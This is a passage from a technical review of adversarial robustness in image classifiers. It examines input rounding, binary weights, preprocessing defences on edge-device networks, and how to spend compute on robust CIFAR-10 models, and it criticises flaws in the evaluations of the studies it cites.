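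| Weights | Input levels | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 256 | 84.3% | 62.2% | 53.6% | 45.5% |
| Full precision | 4 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 43.9% |
| Binary | 256 | 79.7% | 53.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Binary | 4 | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 30.5% |

With four levels, accuracy again held steady for attacks up to 16/255 and collapsed at 32/255, as it would if the attacks started from rounded images. Both networks did worse with four levels than with 256 once the attack was large enough to change the rounded values.

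The same flaw would also have disabled adversarial training, which used a budget of 8/255. If no attack of that size could change a rounded image, the networks were in effect training on clean images. The binary network with four input levels did slightly better without adversarial training. The attack probably did not test these networks, so the results are weak support for Panda and colleagues' conclusion that engineers can skip adversarial training when inputs are coarse and budgets small.

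The results with 256 levels do not have this problem, and they suggest that low precision reduces a network's capacity. Binary networks were harder to train adversarially and less robust on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a binary network with four layers of 6,144 units was more robust than its full-precision counterpart (89.1% against 84.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.1). With 600 units per layer and ordinary training, the binary network was less robust than the full-precision one at budgets of 0.2 and above. Panda and colleagues suggest that extra units compensate for the less flexible weights. Those units would take up some of the memory that binary weights save.

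### Preprocessing on edge devices

Cameras and other edge devices often run small networks on weak hardware, so they are an obvious place to use a preprocessor that needs little computation. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested six preprocessors: blurring, JPEG, median filtering, rounding, resizing, and blurring followed by JPEG. It tested them on the larger ResNet-50 and on two small networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, which save computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels.

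The attack was FGSM, and the attacker did not know about the preprocessor. At the smallest perturbation budget, which changed pixel values by less than one level out of 255, the best preprocessor returned 52.2% of images to the correct class for ResNet-50, 26.0% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNet-B0. At larger budgets, the figure for MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%.

These results contradict the claim that small networks always gain most from preprocessing. But none of the networks were trained adversarially or on preprocessed images, so none could adapt. Stalder and colleagues also used EfficientNet-B0, but trained it on CIFAR-10 with noise and filters in place. It reached 30.8% under a much stronger attack, so the network's design does not make preprocessing useless.

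Some of the measurements also look doubtful. For EfficientNet-B0, the recorded difference between clean and attacked images was the same at every attack budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling and exclude the network from their comparison of image quality, but wrongly scaled inputs could also have affected the attack and the preprocessors. Attacks made for MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet-50 every time, and vice versa, which is implausible given that direct attacks at the smallest budget succeeded only 91% to 94% of the time.

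They propose using preprocessing to detect attacks instead, by rejecting an image if the network's output changes a lot after preprocessing. Their results with EfficientNet-B0 seem to count against this, because preprocessing changed many correct predictions on clean images and rarely corrected predictions on attacked ones. The rule could therefore reject mostly clean images. It also requires running the classifier twice, which matters on a slow device.

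Rounding took 0.02 milliseconds per image, blurring 0.15 and JPEG compression 0.74, while MobileNetV2 itself took 390. On such a device, simple preprocessing takes almost no time, so the question is whether it makes the network more robust.

### Spending a fixed budget

The table compares ways to improve or shrink a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The figures come from different networks, so they show the rough size of each effect but not an exact ranking.

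| Option | Parameters | Training compute | Computation per image in use | Change in robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network (WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-10) | 6 times | 6 times | 6 times | +3.3 points | AutoAttack on a plain network |
| Longer training and more synthetic images (WRN-28-10) | Same | 6 times | Same | +2.8 points | AutoAttack on a plain network |
| Noise and filters, in training and use | Same | About 1% more at most | About 1% more at most | +1.6 to +6.5 points | Averaged AutoAttack, and the designers' own custom attack |
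| Rounding to 32 levels | Same | None | Almost none | +1.7 points | BPDA with 40 steps |
| Denoiser in front of a finished robust network | A second network | Denoiser training | A second network | −0.9 points | AutoAttack on the whole model |
| Raising sparsity from 80% to 95% (WRN-28-4) | A quarter | Pruning and retraining | Less, on suitable hardware | −0.2 points | AutoAttack on a plain network |

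On the line for plain networks, ten times the compute adds 4.2 points of robust accuracy, so doubling it adds about 1.3. A denoiser that doubles the compute for training and use should therefore add more than 1.3 points to be worth having. The best denoiser from Zhou and colleagues slightly lowered the robust accuracy of an already robust classifier. Diffusion purifiers need far more compute still, and they mainly help against types of attack that the classifier was not trained on.

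Fixed filters pass this test easily. Ten bilateral filters take about 3.6 million operations, compared with 1.7 billion for one pass through WRN-28-4. Even 50 filters add only about 1% more compute. The same increase would improve a plain network by about 0.02 points, so on these figures almost any real gain from the filters justifies the extra compute.

The other drawbacks of noise and filters matter more. They lowered clean accuracy by about a point in the networks trained for 400 epochs, although clean accuracy rose slightly after longer training. Using extra compute to train the plain WRN-28-10 for longer raised both clean and robust accuracy. Random noise also increases the compute needed to test the defence, which the budget should include.

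The best option depends on which resource is scarce. If the device limits the size of the network, the safest option is to train longer with more synthetic images, because this adds nothing to the finished network and AutoAttack is a reasonable test of the result. Pruning a larger robust network is also promising on small images, but much less so on ImageNet-scale tasks. If training compute is scarce, noise and filters offer the largest measured gain for the compute used, but that gain is the least certain to last.

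This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a small network. The network has to train with the noise and filters in place, so a fair comparison takes two training runs, one with them and one without. Each run takes about seven hours for WRN-28-4, which leaves plenty of time to attack the result properly. A single WRN-82-12 run takes about 20 days on eight graphics cards, so it takes much less compute to discover on the small network that a gain fails under a better attack.
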